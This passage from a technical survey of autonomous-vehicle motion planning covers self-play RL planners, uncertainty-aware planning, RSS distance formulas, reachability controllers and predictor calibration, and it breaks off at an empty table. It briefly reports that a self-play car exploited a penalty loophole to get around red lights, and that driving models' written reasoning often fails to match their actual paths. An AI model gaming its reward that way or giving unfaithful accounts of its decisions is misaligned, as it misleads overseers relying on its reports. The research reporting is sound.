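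No vehicle can observe another's weights, goal or acceleration, so in a merge the network has to choose an action that works well across all the drivers who might be in the other car. The network's equivalent of the 20% is the share of simulated drivers who refuse in that situation. That share depends on the ranges of the random weights and on what the network has learned so far, and nobody sets it directly or checks it against real drivers. The network also chooses each action from the current situation alone, so it cannot accumulate evidence about one driver over several seconds as a particle filter does. At deployment, developers set the ego's driving style by fixing its own weights, as *CounterPlay* (2026) describes for a similar planner.

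### How the self-play results hold up

Apple's planner outscored the best specialised planners on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. In Waymax it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided five of those. They attribute most of the rest to other vehicles swerving into the planner's car or to scenes that began with vehicles already touching. The scenes in nuPlan and Waymax come from recordings of real traffic, but variants of the IDM controlled the other cars during the tests. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the planner would handle drivers who refuse to yield.

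The study's best-known figure is 17.5 years of driving, or over 3 million km, between incidents. It comes from a test in Gigaflow itself, with less random disturbance than in training and every vehicle's weights set to favour safety. The paper's comparison with American drivers, who average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, means little because the ego drove among careful copies of itself.

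In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu tried the same approach on a map of their own city. Their two networks scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on a set of CARLA routes where Apple's scored 93. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and had never trained on CARLA's maps, so the gap does not refute Apple's result. The randomised weights did produce different driving styles. Vehicles with a very low penalty for collisions were involved in about half of all crashes, although fewer than a fifth of vehicle pairs included such a vehicle.

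At some junctions, the car used the oncoming lane to get around a red light, because the penalty applied only to crossing the stop line in its own lane. Sisask and colleagues also staged 63 encounters in which a car on a main road met one waiting to enter from a side road. No cars collided, but the car with priority gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one encounter. Two copies of a network can avoid crashes by following such a convention, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait. The researchers conclude that their planners rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

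A small amount of human driving can correct some of this. Cornelisse and colleagues trained an imitation network on 30 minutes of recordings. They then trained a driving policy through self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for crashing or leaving the road, and a penalty when the policy's action probabilities differed greatly from the imitation network's. Among replayed traffic, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% of scenes to 0.7%, less than half the rate of SMART, which was trained on 52 days of recordings, but the share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

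Those 30 minutes amount to about 200 nine-second scenes, and the network copied only the recording car in each, not the other drivers. A network can learn general conventions from these scenes, such as keeping to one's lane, but they contain little variety in driving style. The replayed drivers also couldn't react to the planner, so the test does not show whether real drivers would make room for it.

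Self-play may not be essential either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared it with training a single car among replayed and IDM-driven traffic, and found no consistent advantage to self-play.

### Training on a worse forecast

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, combine reinforcement learning with a forecast of what nearby drivers will do. The June 2026 planner gives each driver a probability for each of five moves: holding speed, accelerating, braking, or changing lane to the left or right. It then measures how undecided the forecast is by its entropy,

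*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

which is zero when one move is certain and grows as the probabilities even out. A weighted average over nearby drivers, in which closer ones count for more, gives a radius *ε*. During training, the planner values each action under the least favourable probabilities *q* that satisfy

½(|*q*₁ − *p*₁| + |*q*₂ − *p*₂| + …) ≤ *ε*

This is an ambiguity set like those in the previous section, except that its size changes with the forecast. In the merge, with two possible responses and one other car, a forecast 20% chance of refusal has an entropy of 0.50, so training allows for a refusal probability of up to 70%. For a 1% forecast, the entropy is 0.06 and the limit is only about 7%. The method therefore protects against errors in uncertain forecasts, but offers little protection when a forecast puts nearly all the probability on the wrong response. With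 five possible moves, the entropy can exceed 1. The set then includes every possible forecast, so the planner trains for the worst response.

The researchers tested the planner in SUMO, a traffic simulator, with three mixtures of driving styles. Aggressive drivers made up 10% of the human-driven cars in the cautious mixture, 20% in the balanced one and 60% in the aggressive one. The table compares the planner with rMAPPO, a reinforcement learning method, and MVCM, a car-following rule. Each cell gives travel time in simulation steps, then acceleration cost, which is the root mean square of the car's acceleration.

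| Traffic | Uncertainty-aware planner | rMAPPO | MVCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cautious | 11.4 / 0.164 | 12.9 / 0.819 | 14.6 / 0.901 |
| Balanced | 14.0 / 0.454 | 14.7 / 0.787 | 14.8 / 0.885 |
| Mostly aggressive | 20.9 / 0.174 | 18.2 / 0.762 | 19.5 / 1.042 |

In aggressive traffic, the new planner took 15% longer than rMAPPO, but its acceleration cost was 77% lower. This would be expected of a planner that plans for worse behaviour from other drivers when its forecasts are uncertain. Cheng and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of robustness, but they give no collision rates for this comparison, and smooth driving alone does not show that the car avoided danger.

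The range of driving styles was also narrow. All the human-driven cars followed the IDM with the same desired time gap, whether aggressive or cautious. Their styles differed only in minimum gap, from 1.6 to 2.6 m, and in a setting for how imperfectly they drove.

### From camera images to a path

End-to-end models must also perceive the other car, so when one crashes, the cause could be poor perception or a poor choice of path. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) separated the two by keeping the perception of UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model, and replacing only its learned planner with sixteen textbook planners. These use hand-written rules to search for a path and a speed.

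Nine of the sixteen textbook planners outscored UniAD's planner in 436 simulated scenes with realistic camera images. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, and UniAD's scored 32.0. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenes, compared with 13 for the best textbook planner. The textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steered at the ego vehicle. Checking for conflicts along a forecast path helps little when the forecast does not include a hostile driver.

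The result applies to one learned planner. A newer end-to-end model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenes. "Look" also compiled scores from nuPlan, where every planner receives perfect information about the other cars.

| Planner | Method | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic | Hard scenes, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best on nuPlan | Rules | 90.0 | 90.4 | 79.3 |
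| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Imitation and rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 82.0 |

The imitation planner lost seven points when the other cars began to react, while the other planners' scores barely changed. Reactions make the scene diverge from the recording, so this may be the drift problem again. Adding rules to the imitation planner recovered the lost points, and the combination has the best score in every column. The hard scenes were chosen because they were difficult for PDM-Closed, so that planner looks worse on them than it would on a neutral selection.

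### Reasons that may not steer the car

Some end-to-end models also write out their reasoning, which might seem to restore a readable belief. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes a short explanation and then produces a path. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved the quality of the reasoning by 45%, as graded by another AI model, and its consistency with the path by 37%.

Independent tests of later versions are less encouraging. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, compared the actions stated in such models' reasoning with the paths the models produced in rare situations such as accidents and road closures. Alpamayo 2 planned better than any other model tested, but its path matched all its stated actions in only 14% of scenes. When the two differed, the stated action was usually better.

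*CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with contradictory instructions, such as to brake hard or accelerate. The model produced nearly the same path each time, as long as it still had its camera images or a record of its own motion. If such a model writes that it is waiting because the other driver has not slowed, the sentence may describe the scene correctly but not explain why the car waited. A safety assessor therefore can't use the text as a record of the planner's belief.

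### What companies say they build around learned planners

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Wayve is already deploying such models on public streets. PlusAI says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it trains its automated trucks by self-play to prepare them for rare interactions.

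Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a middle course, in which the parts of one large model are trained together, but the model also outputs readable items such as objects and lanes. Waymo uses large "teacher" versions of the model to train smaller ones that fit in the car, and improves the driving through reinforcement learning in simulation. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed path. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer uses AI and tests paths against physical limits and traffic law.

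A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has far more experience of driverless operation than most of its rivals, but Axios points out that stricter standards would also favour the company with the longest record.

NVIDIA describes an end-to-end system, which runs Alpamayo, alongside a conventional system with safety-certified perception and planning. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes independent checks that accompany the Alpamayo model.

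These are the companies' own descriptions, and Waymo's two posts and NVIDIA's safety page give no figures for how often the checks reject a path, miss a dangerous one, or stop a safe one. Those figures matter in cases like the merge. Moving into a 30 m gap ahead of a car doing 28 m/s breaks no physical limit and need not break any traffic law, and whether it is dangerous depends on what the other driver does next. A checking layer therefore needs its own assumption about the driver. If it uses the planner's forecast, any error in that forecast will affect both. Rule-based layers avoid this by assuming the same fixed range of behaviour for every driver.

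### Assurance without a readable belief

If a planner keeps an explicit belief about whether another driver will yield, engineers can look up what that belief was at the time of a merge that forced the driver to brake hard. A 5% probability that the driver would not yield suggests a problem with the predictor, while 43% suggests that the planner accepted too much risk. Over thousands of merges, engineers can also compare the stated probabilities with how often drivers did not yield. A learned planner that outputs only a path allows neither check. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) says that this opacity makes formal verification and debugging extremely challenging.

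Defenders of learned planners can fairly object that readable beliefs are often wrong. Because its driver model was poor, the particle filter discussed earlier would put the probability that a considerate driver was aggressive close to 1. But engineers could at least see the error in the filter's output and trace it to the model.

One alternative is to keep the decision simple. Wang, Fernandez and Stiller, in *High-Level Decision Making for Automated Highway Driving via Behavior Cloning*, simulate each possible merge many times and score it for progress, comfort, risk and politeness. They use imitation learning only to set the weights that turn those scores into a choice. An engineer can inspect both the scores and the weights, although the risk score still depends on how the simulated drivers respond.

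Another approach is to examine the network from outside. Apple's researchers removed nearby vehicles one at a time to see which ones affected the planner's action. They also mapped the output of a second network, which estimates future reward, and found that it gave low values to positions just ahead of a fast-approaching car. In the merge, such tests could show whether the planner responds when the other car fails to slow, but not what probability of refusal its action was based on.

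Researchers can also examine a model's internal features. The work on mechanistic interpretability found groups of features in an end-to-end model that correspond to the intended route and the car's motion, and that respond systematically when the scene changes. A feature that tracked whether another driver was about to yield would be closer to a belief about that driver, but engineers would still have to show that the planner used it.

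*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes another option, in which the learned model proposes paths and the safety argument rests on the layer that checks them rather than on the model. If that layer is included in training, the planner can learn to propose acceptable paths, but the layer may become harder to certify. If it is left out of training, it can hide a weak planner and cause abrupt braking or deadlock.

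Developers have to count failures to establish any safety property they cannot verify by inspection. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues put the required failure rate at about one in 10 million to 100 million hours of driving. A thousand cars driving day and night would need nearly 14 months to cover 10 million hours, and if the network changed substantially during that time, the earlier hours might no longer count.

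## Keeping an escape open whatever the other driver does

Counting failures takes millions of hours of driving, so some engineers try to prove beforehand that a vehicle will not cause certain kinds of crash. They replace probabilities, such as a 20% chance that the other driver will not yield, with limits on what any driver might do, such as a longest reaction time and a weakest braking rate. Their planner accepts a plan only if the automated vehicle stays safe for every behaviour within those limits, while a risk-weighted planner accepts any plan whose danger is improbable enough.

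### How much room a following car needs

The best-known method of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving, and calculated that demonstrating this rate through test driving would take about 30 billion miles.

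"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" turns the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, into formulas for five everyday driving rules. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way before others give it. They should be careful where they cannot see far, and they must avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

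The formula for following another car starts from a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes at its hardest. The driver behind needs time to react, may be speeding up in the meantime, and then brakes less hard. A car that brakes at rate *b* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*b*) before it stops. The gap must be at least the rear car's total stopping distance minus the front car's:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

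Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear driver's reaction time, *a* is their highest acceleration during that time, *b* is the weakest braking they will then apply, and *B* is the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, any gap is enough. If *B* is greater than *b*, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so it is enough to check the final positions.

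In the merge, the human is the rear driver. If the ego moves over at 25 m/s and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 39 m. If the human takes 1 second to react and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second, the human's car covers 29 m and reaches 30 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 112.5 m, so the gap must be about 102 m. If the human instead stays at 28 m/s while reacting and then brakes at 6 m/s², the car covers 28 m and then 65 m, so the gap must be about 54 m. The actual gap is only 30 m, so RSS rules out the merge under both sets of assumptions.

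### What each driver must do when the gap is too short

RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. It then prescribes a "proper response" for each driver. If one car is following another and the gap becomes too short, the rear driver may accelerate at up to *a* during the reaction time, but must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If the rear car stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front driver must not brake harder than *B*.

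The merge is different because the gap is too short from the start, and the cars are safe only because they are in separate lanes. The ego's sideways movement creates the danger, so the ego has to stop moving sideways. The other driver may hold 28 m/s.

The safe sideways distance is also calculated from a bad case, in which both cars accelerate towards each other for the reaction time and then brake sideways. Suppose they accelerate at 0.2 m/s² for 1 second, brake at 0.8 m/s², and must end up at least 10 cm apart. Two cars 1.8 m wide, centred in lanes 3.5 m wide, are 1.7 m apart. If the ego drifts at 0.3 m/s, it needs a gap of about 0.8 m, so it can drift as far as the lane line to test the other driver. At 0.9 m/s, the pace of a four-second lane change, it needs a gap of 2.0 m, so the situation is dangerous at once.

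If somebody else fails to respond properly, RSS also requires the driver to take an evasive manoeuvre that would prevent the crash, provided that it does not break the rules towards any other road user. To test a manoeuvre, RSS assumes that the offender carries on as before.

### What the proof covers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over time that a car which always responds properly never hits the car in front, as long as it starts at a safe distance and the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than *B*. The gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen. When the gap becomes unsafe, the formula still leaves the rear car enough room to stop, so the unsafe period ends with either a safe gap or a stationary rear car. The same reasoning applies to each later unsafe period.

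The extended proof covers lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users, and its conclusion is that no collisions can occur if everyone follows the rules. As *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out, the proof places constraints on all traffic participants, not only the ego vehicle. This matters in the merge because the ego vehicle ends up in front, where its safety depends on the proper response of a driver whose style is unknown.

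RSS also requires little computation. The ego car can check each nearby car separately and obey the strictest resulting limit, because the rules never conflict. To avoid conflicts, the basic rules do not require a front car to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind, since the front car might also need to brake for the vehicle ahead.

The rules include little about how to drive well, so engineers can combine them with almost any planner, including a learned one. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a common arrangement in which the main planner drives while the car keeps the RSS distance. If the gap becomes too short, a simpler controller carries out the proper response, and the main planner resumes once the gap exceeds the RSS distance by some margin. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies a model of the same choice between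 free driving and evasion. The proofs are about idealised cars, so they do not show that the sensors measure distances correctly.

### Driving style returns as parameters

The parameters of the RSS formula describe a driver, even though the formula has no term for driving style. The table shows how far apart the cars in the merge must be for four assumed drivers, if the ego car may brake at up to 8 m/s².

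| Assumed driver behind | Reaction time | Acceleration while reacting | Braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up, then brakes moderately | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 102 m |
| Slow to react | 2 s | 0 | 6 m/s² | 82 m |
| Holds speed, then brakes firmly | 1 s | 0 | 6 m/s² | 54 m |
| Alert, brakes as hard as the ego | 0.5 s | 0 | 8 m/s² | 24 m |

A 30 m merge is acceptable only with the last driver. The IDM's desired gaps for the same merge ran from 45 m for an aggressive driver to 107 m for a timid one, so choosing RSS parameters can matter about as much as estimating a driver's style. But a developer fixes the parameters in advance and applies them to every driver.

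A 1-second reaction time is not an especially cautious assumption. The mean brake reaction times reported earlier ranged from 0.73 to 1.62 seconds, depending on the situation. Where the mean is 1 second, about half of drivers will be slower.

Suppose the ego merges 54 m ahead of a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the ego then has to brake at 8 m/s². The driver needs 14 m more room to stop and hits the stationary ego at about 13 m/s. One of the theorem's assumptions was false here, so the collision does not disprove the theorem.

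A broken assumption does not always lead to a crash. If the ego merges 102 m ahead of a driver who then accelerates at 1.5 m/s² for four seconds, the gap shrinks to 78 m. At the driver's new speed of 34 m/s, the formula requires a gap of 158 m. There is no collision if the ego can keep its speed, but it is no longer guaranteed to be able to brake hard without being hit.

Developers can set the front car's maximum braking, because the front car is the ego. Limiting it to 6 m/s² would reduce the distance for the third driver in the table from 54 m to 41 m, but the ego might then hit something ahead that harder braking would have avoided.

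### Deciding what is reasonably foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, since these determine what one driver may assume about another. IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards, took a step in that direction in April 2022 with standard 2846, which lists assumptions that developers must at least consider when they build a safety model like RSS. IEEE still lists the standard as active (IEEE, 2022).

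The assumptions concern "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". In the merge, one driver in five does not yield, and some of them speed up. Acceleration is therefore foreseeable, which favours the 102 m calculation over the 54 m one. The overview also quotes a regulation that allows developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using that figure instead of 8 m/s² increases the two distances to 110 m and 62 m.

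According to the IEEE working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee that the overall system is safe. Such errors matter here too, because if the other car is doing 29 m/s and the ego's tracker reports 28, the ego will keep a distance of 54 m when it needs 60 m.

IEEE has since issued a companion document, 3321, which explains how to choose and validate values for the assumptions. An amendment, 2846a, adds further scenarios and types of road user. In a May status report, IEEE (2026) said that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. The report lists eight companies with voting rights, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, and says regulators occasionally attend as observers. The companies that use the assumptions therefore also write them, which is quite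 different from what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind.

### Every place the other car could be

RSS gives a formula for each type of encounter. Reachability analysis is more general. It uses a model of how vehicles move to calculate every state they could reach.

Forward reachability starts from the present and computes where the other car could be at each later time. Suppose the human driver in the merge can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s². The front of the car will be between 24 and 29 m further on after one second, and between 49 and 128 m further on after four. The ego's rear bumper starts 30 m ahead and, at 25 m/s, reaches 130 m after four seconds, so the ego is still clear by 2 m. About 0.2 seconds later, the human's car could reach it. A planner that checks four seconds ahead would therefore accept a lane change that a planner checking five seconds ahead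 would reject.

The set of possible positions grows so quickly that planners usually look only a short time ahead and recalculate often. They can also narrow the set on legal grounds. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) describes work by Althoff and co-authors that leaves out any behaviour for which the other driver alone would be to blame in a crash. That would exclude accelerating into the back of the automated vehicle.

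Many planners use these sets to prepare a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency path that ends in a safe state such as standstill and avoids every position the others could occupy on the way. In each cycle, the planner proposes the next piece of its intended path and looks for a fail-safe trajectory that starts where that piece ends. If it finds one, the ego drives the piece; otherwise, the ego follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle, which the planner has already checked. By induction, the ego always has an escape, provided it had one at the start and others stay within the assumed limits.

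Branch MPC, described earlier, also plans a way to turn back, but only for the responses the predictor lists. A fail-safe trajectory must work for every response within the limits, however unlikely.

Early in the merge, the ego can escape by straightening up and, if necessary, stopping before the lane ends. Braking to a stop from 25 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 52 m, so the ego loses this escape once it is less than 52 m from the end of the lane. It also loses the escape soon after crossing the line, because braking then brings the car behind closer and the lorry ahead prevents the ego from speeding up. From that point no manoeuvre is safe if the driver behind refuses to slow, so the ego has to rely on an assumption about that driver.

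### A safety controller that acts 100 times a second

Checking against the forward set leaves out the ego's ability to react later. If the other car swerves, the ego can swerve too. Backward reachability accounts for this by working back from a collision to find every situation from which the other driver could force a crash whatever the ego did. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller built on this idea and tested on a full-size car.

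They describe each situation *x* by seven numbers, covering the cars' relative position and heading, their speeds and the ego's rotation. For each situation they calculate *V*(*x*), the smallest separation the two cars would reach if the human tried to collide and the ego tried to escape, both as well as possible. The situation is unsafe if

*V*(*x*) ≤ 0

The calculation covered about 10 million combinations and took roughly 70 hours, but the car only has to look up the results. The planner proposes a path about three times a second, and the controller issues commands 100 times a second. When *V* falls to 0.05 or less, the controller chooses only among commands that satisfy

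minimum over the human's actions of (rate of change of *V*) ≥ 0

so that *V* does not fall further even if the human does the worst thing possible. Among those commands it picks the one that best follows the planned path. The ego can therefore still nudge towards another car to signal its intention.

In the tests, two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance. Only the ego was a real, full-size car. The "human" car was usually a virtual vehicle that a person steered with a joystick. It averaged about 8 m/s, and the ego had access to its exact position. In other runs, the human car was a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled model that travelled at about 4 m/s, and the ego had to track it with lidar. The person driving sometimes swerved carelessly into the ego's path.

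Leung and colleagues compared three controllers. One followed the planned path and did not react to the swerve. Another switched to the strongest possible avoidance manoeuvre when danger was near, and ended up well outside its lane. The new controller braked and swerved less than the switching controller. It was almost as safe, by a measure based on *V*, and almost as smooth as the one that only followed the path. In some faster runs, however, it also left the road, so the team added a limit representing a wall at the edge.

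The ego avoided collisions, but *V* dropped below zero in every case, so the strict guarantee failed. The calculation had assumed that the ego could steer instantly, but its steering takes about 2 seconds to turn from one extreme to the other. *V* could fall from 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, and −0.3 means that the cars would overlap by 30 cm if both sides played perfectly. Setting the alarm above 0.5 would have given the steering more time, but it would also have prevented the ego from swapping lanes, even with a considerate driver.

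The experiments show that such a controller can run fast enough on a real car and improve on one that ignores the threat, but not that it works on a motorway. The stored results cover speeds of up to 12 m/s and cars within 15 m of each other lengthwise, which excludes the merge at 25 and 28 m/s. They also cover only one other car, with the same power and grip as the ego. Leung and colleagues accept that absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic, and suggest using *V* to favour less severe collisions when no option is safe.

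### Trusting a driver who behaves as expected

Worst-case limits make a planner safe but not cooperative. Naumann and colleagues combine them with a planner that expects other drivers to cooperate and keeps checking whether they do. The planner looks for the set of movements that is best for all the vehicles together, counting comfort and perceived safety. It also prepares a conservative fallback, such as staying out of the area where paths cross. It then calculates

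expected cost = *p* × (cost of the cooperative plan) + (1 − *p*) × (cost of the fallback)

where *p* is the probability that the others are behaving as the model says. To deal with style, the planner treats each driver first as dynamic and then as defensive. If the answer to who should go first depends on which they are, the situation is ambiguous and *p* falls.

In the tested version, *p* starts at 50% and changes once a second. If the total cost has risen by no more than half, the planner halves the gap between *p* and 100%, so repeated updates take *p* from 50% to 75%, 87.5%, 93.75% and 96.9%. If the cost has risen by more, the planner halves *p*. When waiting any longer would make the fallback require braking harder than 3 m/s², the ego continues only if *p* is above 95%. The driver has to behave as expected for four seconds before *p* passes that threshold. The merge allows about two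 seconds, so the ego would turn back while it could still do so gently.

A separate check runs 100 times a second and ignores *p*. The ego vehicle passes this check if it can stop before the shared area, if it has the RSS distance, or if it will leave the area before the other car could physically get there. Otherwise it carries out the RSS response, usually full braking. A mistake about a driver's cooperation should then reduce comfort but not safety.

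Naumann and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation. At a narrowing in the road, two cars that each planned on the assumption that the other would hold its speed both stopped and waited. Two cars with the new planner passed through without a deadlock. When the other driver ignored the ego car, the planner detected this early and yielded. The two cars that passed through had correct models of each other because they ran the same planner, but a model of a human driver might be wrong.

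### The objection that the limits are too cautious

Worst-case limits can also produce a frozen robot, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out to avoid. A car surrounded by others cannot prevent every crash, and never being surrounded would mean "staying in the parking lot". If the front car could brake infinitely hard, the ego car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. At 30 m/s and with braking of 10 m/s², that requires a gap of 45 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that drivers on motorways often keep much less.

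By this standard, RSS can be too cautious as well. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the rear car takes 1 second to react, without accelerating, then brakes at 6 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The formula then requires a gap of 49 m. In the highD recordings, the most common gap at a cut-in was about one second, which is 30 m at that speed. A planner with these settings would reject merges that people commonly make.

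One reply is that RSS lets the ego merge in front of a driver who will have to brake, as long as that driver has reasonable time and room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a stricter rule, under which a car may change lane only if nobody has to adjust, because it would block traffic.

Automated cars can also use more favourable parameters for themselves. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds without accelerating, and brakes as hard as the car in front, needs a gap of only 6 m at 30 m/s. This lets the automated car follow more closely, though few passengers would be comfortable at that distance. It does not help in the merge, where the required gap depends on the human driver's reaction time.

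Choosing the limits therefore involves the same compromise as choosing a risk level. Wider limits cover more drivers but reject more merges. Stating the limits lets an assessor dispute a specific value, such as a reaction time of 1 second.

### The objection that blameless is not the same as safe

RSS assigns responsibility for a crash to whoever did not respond properly. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes this as a line between assertive driving, which is permitted, and aggressive driving, which is not. It describes the line as social because it depends on what a society accepts. A car that stays within what is permitted can still be in a crash that a more careful driver would have avoided.

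Suppose the ego merges 70 m ahead of the human driver, brakes hard for a queue, and is hit from behind. The human is responsible if the rules require a gap of 54 m, but the ego is responsible for the same crash if they require 102 m.

A pedestrian example in the original RSS paper is harder to accept. A pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. Many human drivers would slow down if the pedestrian looked drunk or was a small child, and a planner with a good predictor could do the same. RSS permits this but doesn't require it, so a planner designed only to satisfy the rules may not slow down.

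Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can answer that their rules require more than avoiding blame, since a car must also take an evasive manoeuvre when one is available. But this duty begins only once the situation is dangerous, and in the merge the lorry ahead and the end of the lane may leave the car nowhere to go. They also acknowledge that nobody is clearly responsible for some crashes. If the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, the ego car may hit that vehicle even though it kept a proper distance from the car it was following.

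The strongest reply from defenders of RSS is that no car can prevent every crash by its own behaviour, so any provable guarantee has to leave some out. This is a better reason to use RSS as a minimum, with a planner above it that also tries to avoid crashes that would be somebody else's fault, than to treat compliance as proof of safety. The number of people hurt depends on how often real drivers exceed the assumed limits, which developers have to estimate from data that contain few extreme events.

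## How far a predictor's stated uncertainty can be trusted

Planners that weigh several possible futures rely on stated probabilities, and even worst-case limits depend on an estimate of how often drivers exceed them. Both kinds of estimate need to be calibrated, meaning they must match how often drivers do what was predicted. Developers can check calibration well for common behaviour, but only very weakly for the rare behaviour that causes crashes.

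### Comparing forecasts with what drivers did

Researchers usually rank predictors by the distance between predicted and actual paths. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) describes the two most common scores, minADE and minFDE. Both use the predicted path closest to the one the driver took. minADE is the average distance between those two paths, and minFDE is the distance between their endpoints.

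Neither score uses the probabilities. Suppose one of six predicted paths in the merge has the human driver speeding up, and the driver does speed up. The predictor gets the same score whether it gave that path 20% or 0.1%, although the planner might wait in the first case and merge in the second. *AeroCast* (2026), which describes a predictor for flying obstacles, notes that researchers mostly judge the probabilities indirectly, through scores like these.

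A direct test groups the forecasts by their stated probability and compares each group with the outcomes. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) defines the expected calibration error (ECE) as the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = (*n*₁/*n*) × |*f*₁ − *p*₁| + (*n*₂/*n*) × |*f*₂ − *p*₂| + …

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *n*₁ the number in group 1, *p*₁ their average stated probability and *f*₁ the share in which the event happened. Suppose a predictor gives a 10% chance of refusal for each of 900 merges, and 10% of those drivers refuse. For each of another 100 merges it gives 20%, and 60% refuse. The ECE is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which looks small, but in those 100 merges the ego vehicle meets three times as many refusals as predicted.

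A predictor can also have a perfect ECE and be of little use. If a fifth of all drivers refuse, a predictor that gives every driver a 20% chance of refusing is perfectly calibrated. Another that correctly gives 5% to four fifths of the drivers and 80% to the rest is also perfectly calibrated, but is much more useful to a planner. The Brier score distinguishes the two. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the driver refuses, 0 if not), so lower is better. The first predictor scores 0.16 and the second scores 0.07.

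Researchers often score predictions of whole paths with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the predictor gave to the path the driver took. *DD-MDN* (2026) splits the NLL for a bell curve into two parts. The first penalises confident mistakes, because it grows when the driver ends up many standard deviations from the predicted position, and the second penalises needless vagueness, because it grows with the width of the curve. The true distribution gets the best score on average.

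All these scores are averages, so rare behaviour hardly affects them. Suppose one driver in 1,000 swerves into the automated car's lane, and a predictor puts the chance at one in a million. That estimate is 1,000 times too low, but it worsens the average Brier score by only one millionth and the average logarithmic penalty by about 0.006. Opposite errors within a group can also cancel out. Wang and colleagues report that predictors often overstate their uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in new or complicated ones.

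### Whether better uncertainty makes for better driving

In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores matter to a planner. They gave the same planner forecasts from two closely related predictors, Trajectron++ and HAICU, the second of which can also use the perception system's uncertainty about whether an object is, say, a car or a bicycle. A third set of forecasts assumed that all other road users would hold a constant velocity, with a fixed margin of error. The table gives the results on nuPlan for eight-second forecasts, with other traffic reacting to the ego vehicle.

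| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
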